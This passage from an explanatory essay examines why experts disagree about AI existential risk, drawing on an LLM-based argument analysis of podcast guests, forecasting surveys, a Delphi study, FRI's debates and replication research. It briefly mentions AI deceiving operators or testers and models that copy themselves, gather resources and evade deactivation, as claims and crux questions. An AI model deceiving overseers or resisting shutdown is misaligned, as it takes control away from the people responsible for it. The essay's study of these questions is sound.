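|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 40.1% (28.6%) | 37.8% (29.0%) | 42.3% (24.0%) |
| Forecast | 25.7% (10.7%) | 47.8% (18.9%) | 10.7% (12.1%) |
| Factual | 19.0% (38.6%) | 7.5% (33.8%) | 6.9% (34.2%) |
| Evaluative | 11.1% (16.6%) | 6.7% (15.8%) | 29.6% (25.6%) |
| Definitional | 4.0% (5.5%) | 0.2% (2.5%) | 10.4% (4.1%) |

On existential risk, two thirds of the roots were causal claims or forecasts, although these made up only 39% of the premises. Facts and values were both less common among the roots than at baseline. When Koçak and colleagues counted all divergences, not only the roots, 16.1% were evaluative, almost exactly the baseline share. These value conflicts were more often consequences of another disagreement. A guest who thinks extinction is unlikely may call it wrong to restrict AI, and one who thinks it likely may call it wrong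 not to, even if both weigh lives against liberty in the same way.

Forecasts were more prominent in the debate about jobs. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, and the investor Ray Dalio agreed that AI will eliminate many jobs. But Altman expected new jobs and broadly shared wealth, while Dalio thought the gains would be concentrated and the damage would persist unless governments acted. They also differed in their values, since Dalio thought a change that helps people on average but harms many of them calls for an emergency plan.

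Disagreements about values and definitions were more common in the debate about human relationships. Eugenia Kuyda, who founded the AI companion app Replika, said that 80% of conversations with it make users feel better. The neuroscientist Andrew Huberman didn't dispute this, but said that he values real human interaction more. Measuring loneliness wouldn't settle that disagreement. This debate provided only 36 optimistic and 29 pessimistic conclusions, though, so the difference could be due to chance.

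Within each topic, optimists and pessimists used much the same mix of premise types. This counts against the idea that one camp argues from evidence and the other from values.

### LeCun and Yampolskiy

In their main example, the researchers compare Yann LeCun with Yampolskiy, whose estimate of the probability of catastrophe is at the opposite extreme. LeCun told Fridman that superintelligence will emerge gradually. He expects engineers to start with systems as smart as a cat and add guardrails as they make them smarter, much as they made jet engines safer over decades without starting from a general theory of safety. He also said that people can use good AIs against any that go rogue, and that countermeasures have always followed technological breakthroughs.

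Yampolskiy compared permanent control of a superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine. In his view, AI systems will keep learning and eventually modify themselves, no method of checking them gives complete certainty, and nobody gets a second chance after an existential catastrophe.

The models found seven divergences between these arguments and classified three as roots:

- Will AI improve gradually enough for safety measures to keep up? (forecast)
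- Can good AIs stop rogue ones before the damage is irreversible? (causal)
- Does the history of countermeasures apply to a disaster that allows no recovery? (factual)

The other four divergences depend on the forecast. One is whether engineers can reliably build obedience into AI, and another is whether more capable systems will be easier or harder to control. Koçak and colleagues conclude that both men regard extinction as unacceptable and mostly agree about current facts, and that their dispute reduces to three researchable questions.

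The models recorded the disagreement between LeCun and Yampolskiy as a causal one, about whether gradual improvement can guarantee lasting safety. LeCun concluded that the risks are manageable, and Yampolskiy concluded that nobody can guarantee permanent safety. An engineer could accept both conclusions, just as most airline passengers fly knowing that nobody can guarantee the plane won't crash. So the two men may also disagree about how much risk is acceptable when everyone's life is at stake, which is partly a question of values.

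The second comparison is between Marc Andreessen, a venture capitalist who dismissed arguments for catastrophe as untestable speculation, and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher who described the steps by which an AI might deceive its operators and escape. They disagree partly about what counts as evidence, which is a difference in worldview. Koçak and colleagues acknowledge that their five types don't separate disagreements about the world from disagreements about what justifies a belief, so differences in worldview may be more important than they appear from the percentages.

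### How far to trust the podcast results

Fridman's guests aren't a random sample of technical experts, and many aren't technical experts at all. An interviewer also has reason to invite people with definite opinions, so the study can't show how the many researchers with milder or vaguer views disagree.

About three quarters of the conclusions rested on at least one premise that the guest hadn't stated and the models had inferred. Two doctoral students compared the extracted arguments with summaries of 30 interviews and accepted 196 of 200 without reservation. But models had written those summaries too, and the students checked only the extraction, not the later judgements about which premises conflicted and why. On existential risk, DeepSeek and Claude both found about 74% of the conflicts, and when they found the same one they agreed on its type about 85% of the time. Some of their errors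 would hardly matter. For instance, mistaking a forecast for a causal claim wouldn't change the combined share of the two.

A more serious objection is that people often leave their values unstated, so an analysis of their words could mistake silence for agreement. Koçak and colleagues reply that their method recovers implicit premises, and that 42.5% of the evaluative premises it found were implicit. They add that a forecasting collaboration between opposed experts reached a similar finding, even though the experts had months in which to bring up any unstated values.

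The first part of this reply is only partly convincing. A model fills a gap in an argument with a value that makes the argument work, often one that nearly everyone shares, such as avoiding extinction. It cannot find a value that influenced the guest but plays no part in the stated argument, such as a dislike of regulation or a love of building things.

The method could also miss differences in what people know, because it counts a divergence only if two guests make incompatible claims. If one guest knows about an experiment in which an AI deceived its testers and another has never heard of it, the second won't mention it or deny that it took place, so the models will find no factual disagreement. The low share of factual roots is therefore weaker evidence against the exposure view than it looks.

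### Forecasts of AI's economic effects

A survey avoids some of these problems by asking everyone the same questions. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed economists, employees of AI companies, AI policy researchers, superforecasters and members of the American public. Participants forecast US economic growth and other outcomes for 2030 and 2050. They then repeated the forecasts assuming slow, moderate or rapid progress in AI's abilities by 2030, and gave a probability for each scenario.

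In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the rapid one, it surpasses people at most cognitive and physical tasks. The researchers told participants that the scenarios described what AI could do, not how widely people would use it.

Separate answers about progress and its effects are useful because one overall forecast can hide the reason for a disagreement. Take four imaginary experts:

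| Expert | Probability of rapid progress | Growth if progress is rapid | Growth otherwise | Overall forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 25% | 4% | 2% | 2.5% |
| B | 25% | 8% | 2% | 3.5% |
| C | 75% | 4% | 2% | 3.5% |
| D | 75% | 8% | 2% | 6.5% |

B and C make the same overall forecast but disagree about the pace of AI and its effects. A variance decomposition measures how much each kind of disagreement contributes to the variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean.

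If all four experts used the average growth forecast for each scenario (6% and 2%) but kept their own probabilities, they would disagree only about pace. A and B would then forecast 3% growth overall, and C and D 5%. Each forecast is one percentage point from the mean of 4%, so disagreement about pace contributes a variance of 1.

Disagreement about effects is measured by how much the forecasts differ within each scenario. If progress is rapid, the experts expect growth of either 4% or 8%, each two points from the mean of 6%, so the variance is 4. Otherwise they all agree, so the variance is 0. On average they give each scenario a probability of one half, so disagreement about effects contributes half of 4, or 2. These experts therefore disagree twice as much about what AI would do to growth as about how fast AI will improve.

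Real experts also give a range for each forecast, so some of the total variance comes from their own uncertainty rather than disagreement. Among the economists and AI specialists in the survey, that uncertainty made up about 73% of the variance in forecasts of growth in 2050. Disagreement about growth within a scenario made up 26%, and disagreement about the probability of rapid progress only 0.3%. Karger and colleagues conclude that experts differ mainly over what highly capable AI would do to the economy, and much less over how fast AI will progress. That fits the emphasis in *AI as Normal Technology* on how organisations adopt AI.

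The pace of AI progress matters so little here because most of the experts didn't expect even rapid progress to transform growth. Their median forecast for annual growth in 2050 was 2.4% after slow progress and 4.0% after rapid progress. The gap is only 1.6 points, so even a large disagreement about the probability of rapid progress changes the overall forecast only slightly. The same disagreement would matter far more among people who expect very capable AI to produce growth of 20% a year.

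The conclusion also needs qualification. The decomposition treats slow and moderate progress as one scenario, and that scenario accounts for about three quarters of the disagreement about effects on 2050 growth, partly because the experts thought rapid progress unlikely. Some of that disagreement may be about an ageing population or other matters that have little to do with AI. The scenarios also stop at 2030, so two experts who disagree about AI's progress in the 2030s would appear to disagree about its effects. The 2030 cutoff can't be the whole explanation, since forecasts of growth in 2030 show nearly the same pattern.

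The survey also bears on identity, because differences between the groups were small compared with differences within them. The median economist forecast 3.5% growth in 2050 after rapid progress, and the median AI specialist forecast 5.3%, but the middle half of the AI specialists ranged from 3.1% to 10%. If profession largely determined people's views, members of the same profession should agree more than this. But profession is only one kind of identity, and the AI specialists included both company employees and policy researchers.

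Economists and the public disagreed about policy even though their growth forecasts were similar. Both groups expected growth of about 2.5% in 2030, but only 13.7% of economists supported a job guarantee, which was more popular with the public. The two groups may have different values, or different beliefs about what a job guarantee would do.

### Where 272 risk specialists agreed

Podcast guests and survey participants may not know how their opponents would reply. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* describes a Delphi study, in which experts answer anonymously, read the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The study had three rounds between September and November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all of them.

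Experts rated on a five-point scale how vulnerable various groups were to 24 risks, from fraud to AI that pursues its own goals. The researchers counted a rating as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and most matched it exactly. The experts reached consensus in 81% of cases where the median rating was "extremely vulnerable", but in only 14% where it was "moderately vulnerable". They mostly agreed that the public and people who use AI are highly vulnerable, and that governments and the developers of general-purpose AI bear most of the responsibility.

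The experts didn't agree on priorities. When asked to choose the three risks that worried them most, only 26.8% included weapons and cyberattacks, the most common choice. Power centralization followed with 23.5%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but only twentieth for severity. Experts may have been counting harms that the severity scale didn't capture, or thinking of whatever was most prominent at the time.

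Of the remaining disagreements, the researchers regard those about vulnerability as largely empirical, since better evidence could show who is exposed to a risk. Disagreements about responsibility are largely about values, so more data about misuse wouldn't settle them. One participant argued that makers of general-purpose AI shouldn't bear most of the blame for misuse, because a knife maker held responsible for stabbings would end up selling blunt knives. Another compared AI developers to social media platforms, and thought the platforms should bear the brunt of concern about misinformation even though individuals share it.

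Experts' severity ratings differed most in the probability they gave to catastrophe. Experts disagreed more about risks with no historical record, such as misaligned AI, than about those with some precedent, such as cybercrime. On AI that pursues its own goals, some experts pointed to deceptive behaviour that researchers had already demonstrated, while others said that current systems have no real goals and that any harm comes from human values built into them. That dispute is partly about what causes harm and partly about what a "goal" is.

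The final ratings show the experts' views at the end of the process, but not how far discussion changed those views. Each later round began with participants' previous answers already filled in, so keeping them took no effort. Because the panel consisted of AI risk specialists, the results can't show whether risk skeptics would have converged with them.

### What the content of a dispute reveals about motives

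Taken at face value, the podcast results favour the view that experts reason from different assumptions. They also count against the idea that one camp cares about human survival and the other doesn't. But group loyalty can lead even people who want the same outcome to disagree about facts and causes. Both sides in Kahan's handgun experiment presumably wanted less crime, and they still tended to misread the data in their own side's favour.

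Altman's company, for example, would benefit if people believed his claim that AI will make society much richer. The models classify the claim as a forecast whether he holds it because of the evidence, his position, or both. Koçak and colleagues accept this limit and make no claims about why speakers argue as they do. They worry that disputes now based on forecasts and causes could become conflicts of identity and value, which would be harder to resolve.

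How a person's premises fit together might be a better clue to motive. LeCun expects gradual progress, and he also said that humans have little reason to give AI a drive to dominate and that language models offer no meaningful extra help to someone building a bioweapon. These claims are logically separate, yet all are reassuring, while Yampolskiy's premises all suggest danger. Someone who judged each claim on its merits would more often find some reassuring and others worrying.

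Motivated reasoning could produce this pattern, but so could a general assumption behind all the claims, such as confidence that engineers fix problems as they arise. Interviews also exaggerate the pattern, because people defending a conclusion tend to leave out whatever counts against it. Researchers could ask a random sample of experts about each claim separately, before mentioning catastrophe, and also measure their general assumptions and what they stand to gain or lose. If experts with more at stake gave more one-sided answers than others with the same assumptions and knowledge, differing assumptions alone would not explain the pattern.

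## Whether argument and debate change experts' minds

If experts disagree because they have heard different arguments, a long and well-run debate should bring them closer together. The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), which studies how people predict the future, has twice tested this with debates about the risk from AI.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022. Of the 169 participants, 80 were experts on threats such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics, and 89 were superforecasters. *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* describes a four-stage process with incentives for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. The blogger Scott Alexander explained in Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* that experts would contribute knowledge and superforecasters skill at prediction, and that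 together they should arrive at good estimates.

AI experts and superforecasters stayed far apart on AI. The median AI expert put the chance of AI causing human extinction by 2100 at 3%, and the median superforecaster put it at 0.38%. *Forecasting existential risks* (Karger, 2023) reported "minimal convergence" over the whole forecasting tournament. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) concluded that neither side had materially changed the other's views in four months of discussion.

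The incentives had an unavoidable weakness, since nobody can check a forecast about 2100 in time to pay the forecaster for accuracy. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) had already warned in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that forecasting tournaments suit such questions badly because feedback on accuracy comes so slowly. Critics also thought the debate had been too shallow. Alexander suspected that many participants were new to the arguments about AI and couldn't absorb them while also forecasting a dozen other things. One participant noticed nobody with substantial machine learning expertise, and another said discussion dwindled over the months.

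### Eight weeks of argument about AI

FRI designed its second attempt partly to answer these complaints. It was an adversarial collaboration, in which people who disagree work together to find what would settle the matter. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues) gives the full results, and the team later published the study in *Risk Analysis* as *Belief updating in AI-risk debates* (2025).

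Eleven skeptics and eleven concerned participants took part in April and May 2023. The skeptics were nine superforecasters and two experts from the tournament, all of whom had put the probability of AI-caused extinction below 1% and explained their reasons well. FRI recruited the concerned participants from AI safety researchers and other researchers who knew the subject, starting with suggestions from staff at Open Philanthropy, the foundation that paid for the study.

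The skeptics read a series of essays on why this century might be decisive for humanity, and most of them questioned outside specialists in three one-hour sessions. All participants argued on an online forum and had a video call every two weeks with someone from the other side. On each call, they had to summarise each other's views before looking for questions that might settle the disagreement. The median skeptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median concerned participant spent 31.

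Participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. FRI defined this as extinction, or a collapse that keeps the population below one million or the world economy below $1 trillion a year for at least a million years. The skeptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the concerned participants' median fell from 25% to 20%.

The gap therefore shrank by a fifth, from 24.9 percentage points to 19.9, almost entirely because the concerned group's median fell. The odds implied by that median were about 330 times those implied by the skeptics' median at the start and about 210 times at the end.

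Even this modest narrowing owed little to the debate. Six concerned participants lowered their estimates and none raised them. Three of the six said this was because governments and the public were starting to take the danger seriously, in the months after OpenAI released GPT-4. Only one of the six clearly cited something they might have learned from discussion, a better understanding of how often other species died out after humans appeared. Among the skeptics, five raised their estimates, four lowered them and one corrected a typing error. Their mean fell from 0.54% to 0.46%, while their median rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The rise means very little, because the median in a group of 11 is one person's answer.

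Rosenberg and colleagues considered four explanations for the lasting disagreement. The two sides might have failed to understand each other, expected different things to happen by 2030, expected different things in the longer run, or differed over matters beyond AI.

### Whether the two sides understood each other

At the end, FRI asked everyone for the three best arguments on each side. Skeptics said that extinction would take many steps, that killing everyone is hard, and that theory deserves little weight without real examples. Concerned participants gave much the same list when they described the skeptics' case. Both groups mentioned fast progress, the difficulty of alignment, and commercial pressure to be careless as arguments for concern.

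The skeptics' account of their opponents left out one argument, as a reader of FRI's online summary noticed. Concerned participants had argued that *avoiding* extinction would also take many steps, because many things would have to go right. The omission matters because this argument reverses the skeptics' main point, that extinction would take many steps. Someone who thinks survival is the normal outcome will multiply the probabilities of everything that has to go wrong and get a small probability of extinction. The same method gives a small probability of survival to someone who thinks a more capable species normally displaces a less capable one, because they will multiply the probabilities of everything that has to go right.

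Rosenberg and colleagues call their findings moderate evidence that misunderstanding wasn't the main problem. That seems fair, because they compared the summaries themselves and didn't ask participants whether their opponents had understood them. Some participants complained, unprompted, that the other side hadn't. Still, unequal exposure to the arguments doesn't easily explain the skeptics' low estimates, since they had read the case for concern, could state most of it, and could ask specialists questions.

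### How to score a crux

A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on the larger dispute. FRI and the participants came up with about 250 candidate cruxes, nearly all of which would be resolved by 2030. Participants spent about ten minutes forecasting each of 33 of them, and longer on each of four.

For every candidate, participants gave the probability that the event would happen and the probability of catastrophe if it did. FRI then worked out what they should think if it didn't happen. Suppose an expert puts the risk of catastrophe at 10%. She gives some event a 30% chance and would move to 25% if it happened. Her two possible future estimates, weighted by how likely she thinks each is, must average out to her present one:

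0.30 × 25% + 0.70 × *x* = 10%

So *x* is 2.5% ÷ 0.70, or about 3.6%. She can't consistently claim that the event would alarm her but that its absence wouldn't change her estimate.

FRI's score, the value of information, measures how much of her uncertainty she can expect the answer to remove. The usual measure of uncertainty about a probability *p* is its entropy, −*p* log *p* − (1 − *p*) log (1 − *p*), which is zero when she is sure either way and highest at 50%. With logarithms to base 10, her entropy is 0.141 now. It would rise to 0.244 if the event happened, because 25% is closer to 50%, and fall to 0.067 if it didn't. The weighted average is 0.120, so she expects to lose 0.021, or about 15% of her initial uncertainty, whereas an answer that settled whether the catastrophe will happen would score 100%.

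Most of the study's cruxes scored far lower. Even for each person's best question, the median score was 5.3% for concerned participants and 9.5% for skeptics. Many questions scored zero. In FRI's published data (*adversarial-collab*), a skeptic with the alias Eve put the risk at 3% and the chance of a wave of serious AI-assisted cyberattacks at 15%. Her risk estimate would stay at 3% if the attacks happened, so the question had no value as a crux for her.

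### Why the best crux closed so little of the gap

The question expected to do the most to reduce disagreement between skeptics and concerned participants was whether METR (then called ARC Evals) or a similar group would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading AI models can devise ways to copy themselves, acquire resources and evade deactivation outside the laboratory. Some version of this question ranked first for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a skeptic and a concerned participant. The runner-up, about AI that creates and deploys new AI software, ranked first for only seven.

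Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the typical effect with one pair, a skeptic they call Blake and a concerned participant they call Yael.

| | Now | If evaluators find the abilities | If they don't |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blake's risk estimate | 0.20% | 0.22% | 0.196% |
| Yael's risk estimate | 22.9% | 30.5% | 19.4% |
| Gap in points | 22.7 | 30.3 | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which FRI combined into about 22%. Weighting the two possible gaps accordingly gives an expected gap of about 21.7 points, one point less than now. On the logarithmic scale that FRI used for its scores, the reduction is 5.35%. (The report gives the expected gap as 21.5 points, apparently because it applies that percentage directly to the 22.7.)

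The table shows why the figure is so small. If evaluators find the abilities, Yael becomes more worried, Blake's view hardly changes, and the gap grows. The two get closer only if evaluators don't find them, and then only because Yael's concern falls by three or four points.

A question would be a perfect crux for two people if they disagreed only about its answer, and not about what that answer would mean for the risk. Suppose Alice puts the risk at 1% and Bob at 40%, but both would say 90% if AI made the economy grow explosively by 2030 and less than 1% if it didn't. Once they find out whether the growth happened, they will agree almost completely. Blake and Yael, by contrast, disagree much more about what the evidence would mean than about whether it will appear.

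Skeptics' low estimates also limit how far they can expect to move. Someone at 0.1% can't assign more than a 10% chance to later reaching 1% or higher, because a 10% chance of 1% already accounts for the whole 0.1%. The median skeptic would have moved to 1%, a tenfold increase, if evaluators found the dangerous abilities, but gave that finding only a 1% chance. Also, 2030 is early in a forecast that runs to 2100.

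Several events together might change people's views much more than any one of them, but FRI didn't ask how people would respond to combinations. In a separate project, FRI had AI experts build networks of linked forecasts. *Conditional Trees* (McCaslin, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2024) describes the method. FRI also considered the cruxes suggested in that project for this study.

### Different questions for each side

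Most of what would change a concerned participant's mind would not change a skeptic's. The table gives each group's median probability that an event happens by 2030 and its median estimate of existential risk if it does. The baseline medians for existential risk, which don't assume any of these events, were about 0.1% for skeptics and 25% for concerned participants.

| Event by 2030 | Skeptics: chance | Skeptics: risk if it happens | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk if it happens |
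|---|---|---|---|---|
| Median superforecaster puts AI extinction risk at 5% or more | 5% | 1% | 30% | 28% |
| Three of five named alignment researchers halve their risk estimates | 3% | 0.1% | 20% | 6% |
| Superforecasters think a technology able to cause extinction is over 90% likely by 2100 | 20% | 0.75% | 40% | 25% |
| Experts chosen by the concerned side accept a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% | 0.1% | 5% | 2% |
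| Two major powers are formally at war for a year | 2% | 0.2% | 11.5% | 40% |

A theoretical solution to alignment would remove most of the concerned group's worry but would not change the median skeptic's view of the risk. This is consistent, because she wasn't relying on alignment research to keep the risk low. Many skeptics thought extinction unlikely because it is hard to kill everyone, so they cared more about new weapons.

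Some popular topics were useless as cruxes for both groups. Neither group's median would have changed if US growth averaged 4% a year, or if a law required companies to test AI before release. Sometimes the problem was the question's wording. Both groups thought instrumental convergence was important, but a question about four peer-reviewed demonstrations of it scored zero. One concerned participant thought such demonstrations would be easy to produce, and one skeptic had already reviewed a paper that claimed to contain one.

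Explosive growth, meaning growth of more than 15% in a single year before 2070, would be informative but could widen disagreement, even among people who had expected it. Some participants thought it would show that people can control very powerful AI well enough to profit from it, while others thought it would show that dangerous AI was close.

### Whose change of mind counts

For each side, the most informative question about the years to 2030 was whether people like themselves would change their minds, meaning superforecasters for the skeptics and alignment researchers for the concerned participants. The concerned participants would also give some weight to a shift among superforecasters, but seven of the nine skeptics who answered the question about alignment researchers said a shift in those researchers' views would make no difference. One explained that these researchers seemed to think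 very differently from him, so if they couldn't convince him now, he wasn't sure he should follow them later.

Group loyalty may explain some of this, but Rosenberg and colleagues think it more likely that people treat a trusted colleague's change of mind as a sign of surprising new evidence. That would be sensible if the colleague shares their starting assumptions, because a jump in her estimate then probably means she has learned something.

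The two questions also weren't equivalent. In one, the superforecasters' median rose from about 0.4% to 5%, more than tenfold. In the other, the alignment researchers only halved their estimates, and a researcher who goes from 20% to 10% is still a hundred times above the median skeptic's 0.1%. A skeptic could respect that researcher's judgement and still see no reason to go lower. Rosenberg and colleagues read the answers as a sign that the two sides largely distrust each other's analysis, but it would have been fairer to ask skeptics what they would do if the researchers' estimates fell to 0.1%, or rose sharply.

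### Near agreement over a thousand years

At one participant's suggestion, FRI also asked about a wider range of bad outcomes caused by AI over a much longer period. These included extinction, the loss of half the world's population, and a fall in average well-being to below four on a ten-point scale. For each period, the table gives the median probability that at least one of these outcomes happens. Each figure is a separate median, so the columns don't add up to 100%.

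| Period | Concerned | Skeptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| None by 3023 | 60% | 70% |

Over the full thousand years, the concerned side put the risk at 40% and the skeptics put it at 30%. Both sides also thought AI would probably outperform people at more than 95% of economically relevant cognitive work by 2100, with median probabilities of 88% and 90%. But when FRI asked when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future, the concerned side's median answer was 2045 and the skeptics' was 2450, with three skeptics answering "never".

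Skeptics gave several reasons for that long delay. Robots may lag far behind software, a few important tasks may still need people, and society may decide not to deploy the most powerful systems. Part of the apparent disagreement about whether AI is dangerous is therefore about timing. If a question covers only the years up to 2100, someone who expects disaster in 2300 will be counted as a risk skeptic.

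But the two groups agree less than the totals suggest, partly because the totals combine very different disasters. For AI deliberately causing extinction by 2100, the median was 12% among the concerned participants and 0.02% among the skeptics. For people misusing AI so badly that average well-being collapses by 2100, the skeptics gave the higher figure, 4% against 2%. Extending the deadline also doesn't explain all of the original gap, because the medians were still 32% and 1% when FRI asked about AI killing 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100. Many participants on both sides also acknowledged that nobody has shown that people can forecast centuries ahead.

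### Assumptions that go beyond AI

Rosenberg and colleagues found two broader outlooks behind these forecasts. Skeptics tended to start from the observation that the world usually changes slowly. Concerned participants more often started from the extinctions of large mammals that followed humans' arrival on most continents. They also gave more weight to multi-step theoretical arguments, which the skeptics thought were a poor guide to the future.

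These outlooks fit the view that experts reason soundly from different assumptions, but the evidence for them comes mostly from what people said while arguing about AI. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary pointed out that this is a difference in worldview only if the concerned participants also trust such arguments on other subjects. FRI hasn't tested whether they do. Another commenter suggested that the subject itself might explain the difference. Anyone who predicts a break with the past needs theory to explain why the past is a bad guide, whereas someone who expects continuity can point to the record.

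### Newcomers and experts at a Harvard event

People who are new to the debate change their minds much more easily. In March 2026 Nate Soares, who heads the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and co-wrote the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, spoke at Harvard for about 13 minutes on why sufficiently advanced AI threatens human extinction. He then talked for 35 minutes with Greg Kestin, who teaches physics there and raised counterarguments, and took questions from the audience. Soares and Kestin also wrote the paper about the event, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, so Soares helped evaluate the effect of his own talk.

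Of about 180 people who attended the event, 89 answered the same questions before and after it. They chose one of seven ranges for the probability that AI would cause extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, if companies continued largely unimpeded. The median answer rose from 40–60% to 60–80%.

| Familiarity with the arguments | People | Moved up | Moved down |
|---|---|---|---|
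| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% |
| A moderate amount | 31 | 39% | 10% |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% |
| Expert level | 10 | 0% | 20% |

(One further person had heard nothing at all about the subject.)

None of the ten self-described experts became more worried, and two became less worried. If experts were as likely to become more worried as people who had read "a great deal", there would be about an 8% chance that none of the ten would, so the experts may not differ from this next most informed group. "Expert" here means someone who claimed expert-level familiarity with arguments about AI risk, which could include a philosopher or an activist but exclude an engineer who builds models.

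The steady decline from newcomers to experts is better evidence, and it fits the idea that arguments change minds mainly when people first hear them. But attendees who already knew the arguments well were no more worried beforehand than those who knew little, as they should have been if hearing the case for concern makes newcomers lastingly more worried. Perhaps the effect wears off, or well-read people had also met good counterarguments. Selection could also hide the pattern, because attendees had chosen to come to a talk based on a book with an alarming title, and half of them already put the odds of disaster at about even or higher. Attendees also rated their prior familiarity only after the event, when those who had just changed their minds might be more inclined to say they had known little.

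### Rival explanations for the lack of movement

Opponents in other fields rarely convert each other either. Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025), in *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, questioned 29 scholars from 13 adversarial collaborations, mostly in the behavioural sciences. About 34% reported that someone's beliefs had shifted, 24% reported no shift, and 41% gave a more complicated answer. Nobody said the results had favoured the other side more than their own, and five thought their opponents hadn't changed their views enough. Most of these scholars had new experimental data, whereas FRI's participants had only arguments and forecasts, so it is less surprising that FRI's participants didn't change their minds.

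In their paper on the 2022 tournament, Karger and colleagues suggest an explanation closer to stubbornness. People may look for evidence that confirms what they already think when events are unlikely to prove them wrong soon. As evidence, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not the near future, and overestimated how worried other people were. The long-range forecasts are weak support for this explanation, since anyone who sincerely expects the danger to come later would make them too. Overestimating other people's worry is more clearly a mistake, but it may come from spending time with people who are worried. One tournament participant admitted that he had spent so much time on LessWrong, an online forum where many people worry about AI, that he had mostly forgotten that smart people thought recent progress was hype.

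A person with sound priors might not change her estimate either. Both sides knew about the disagreement before the 2023 study began, and the skeptics had already spent months in the tournament. Someone who has already considered an argument properly has no reason to update when she hears it again. And because the skeptics started from such low probabilities, moderately strong evidence would barely change their percentages. It is harder to explain why each side gave so little weight to the other's *opinion*. If 11 careful people study a question for weeks and reach an estimate 200 times mine, that is evidence that I've missed something, unless I have good grounds to think them unreliable on this subject. Some participants thought they had such grounds, but the study doesn't show whether they were right.

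The arguments may have been weak. A superforecaster who had worked on the 2022 tournament argued this about the concerned side's arguments in the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary. He said long, complicated arguments about the future are usually wrong, and one that fails to persuade careful people with good track records probably is too. He also thought the concerned participants had more reason to be biased, because their sense of mission depends on the danger being real, while a superforecaster loses little by raising a risk estimate from 0.1% to 2%.

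Other commenters replied that FRI had picked these skeptics because their estimates were low, so their failure to change their minds is much weaker evidence than it would be from randomly chosen superforecasters. He conceded the point, but noted that superforecasters hadn't changed their minds in the original tournament either, where nobody had chosen them for their skepticism. Commenters also argued that superforecasters had earned their reputations on geopolitical questions that resolve within months, and that several concerned participants had forecasting records at least as good. FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* later found the tournament's experts and superforecasters about equally accurate on questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

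If an argument must be weak because it failed to persuade the other side, then the case against concern must also be weak. It didn't persuade the concerned participants, several of whom were good forecasters themselves.

The superforecaster is probably right that the participants' identities were not equally at stake, but superforecasters also have a reputation for sober judgement to protect, and one who announced that AI might well kill everyone would put it at risk. If a stronger attachment to their views made people more rigid, the concerned participants should have changed their estimates least, yet they changed them most in percentage points. This is only weak evidence against the objection, because the reason they most often gave did not threaten their identity. Someone who has spent years warning about AI can lower her estimate because governments have finally started to listen, and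 still believe that she was right all along.

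## Whether results and events change experts' minds

The debates about AI risk gave experts plenty of arguments but few new facts. When an expert sees a model solve a problem she expected it to fail, or fail one she expected it to solve, she learns something she couldn't have learned from months of discussion. The most careful measurement of how experts respond to results comes from psychology, where researchers repeated other teams' experiments and could not reproduce many well-known findings.

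### Psychologists and failed replications

*Psychologists Substantially (But Insufficiently) Update Their Beliefs After Replication Evidence* (McDiarmid, 2021) reports a study of 1,096 psychologists, from graduate students to professors. They each read summaries of three published experiments and estimated the probability that each reported effect was more than trivially small. Large teams were repeating those experiments in many laboratories. Between a year and 18 months later, the psychologists read the new results and estimated the probabilities again. McDiarmid also used each person's first answers to calculate what their new estimates would be under Bayes' rule if they fully trusted the replications.

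| What the replication implied | First estimate | Second estimate | Bayes' rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| The effect is less likely to be real | 63% | 28% | 5% |
| The effect is more likely to be real | 68% | 80% | 97% |

On average, the psychologists changed their confidence in the right direction, and by a lot when a replication was disappointing. But they moved only about 60% as far as Bayes' rule required when they should have lost confidence, and about 40% as far when they should have gained it. The shortfall looks larger in odds. A psychologist with the average estimates would have treated a disappointing replication as evidence of about 4 to 1 against the effect, when under Bayes' rule it was about 30 to 1.

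But full trust is a demanding assumption. Suppose a psychologist started at 63% and thought there was a one in five chance that the new team had botched the experiment, making its result uninformative. If the result didn't change that suspicion, she should end at about 17% rather than 5%, so a modest doubt could explain much of the shortfall. A gap remained even when psychologists gave a replication the best possible marks for quality and for similarity to the original: they ended at 17% on average, while the calculation gave 4%. But those marks were on three-point scales, so a researcher could give an experiment top marks and still have some doubt about it.

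McDiarmid looked for signs of motivated reasoning and found few. He asked some of the psychologists, chosen at random, to predict how they would respond to six possible results before they knew the real one. They later changed their estimates at least as much as they had predicted. There was also no good evidence that people became more critical of a replication's methods after it contradicted them. Those who most wanted a finding to hold up lowered their estimates more than others when the evidence was against it, because they had started higher. Among people with the same first estimate, each extra point of personal investment on a five-point scale went with a second estimate about two percentage points higher, a small effect. Psychologists who considered themselves experts on bias updated no better than their colleagues.

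These results count against the view that experts generally resist unwelcome evidence. But the test was gentle. Participants answered privately, and most were presumably judging other people's experiments, so few had a career at stake. McDiarmid also made sure that everyone read the replication, which many might not have done otherwise.

### Whether science waits for funerals

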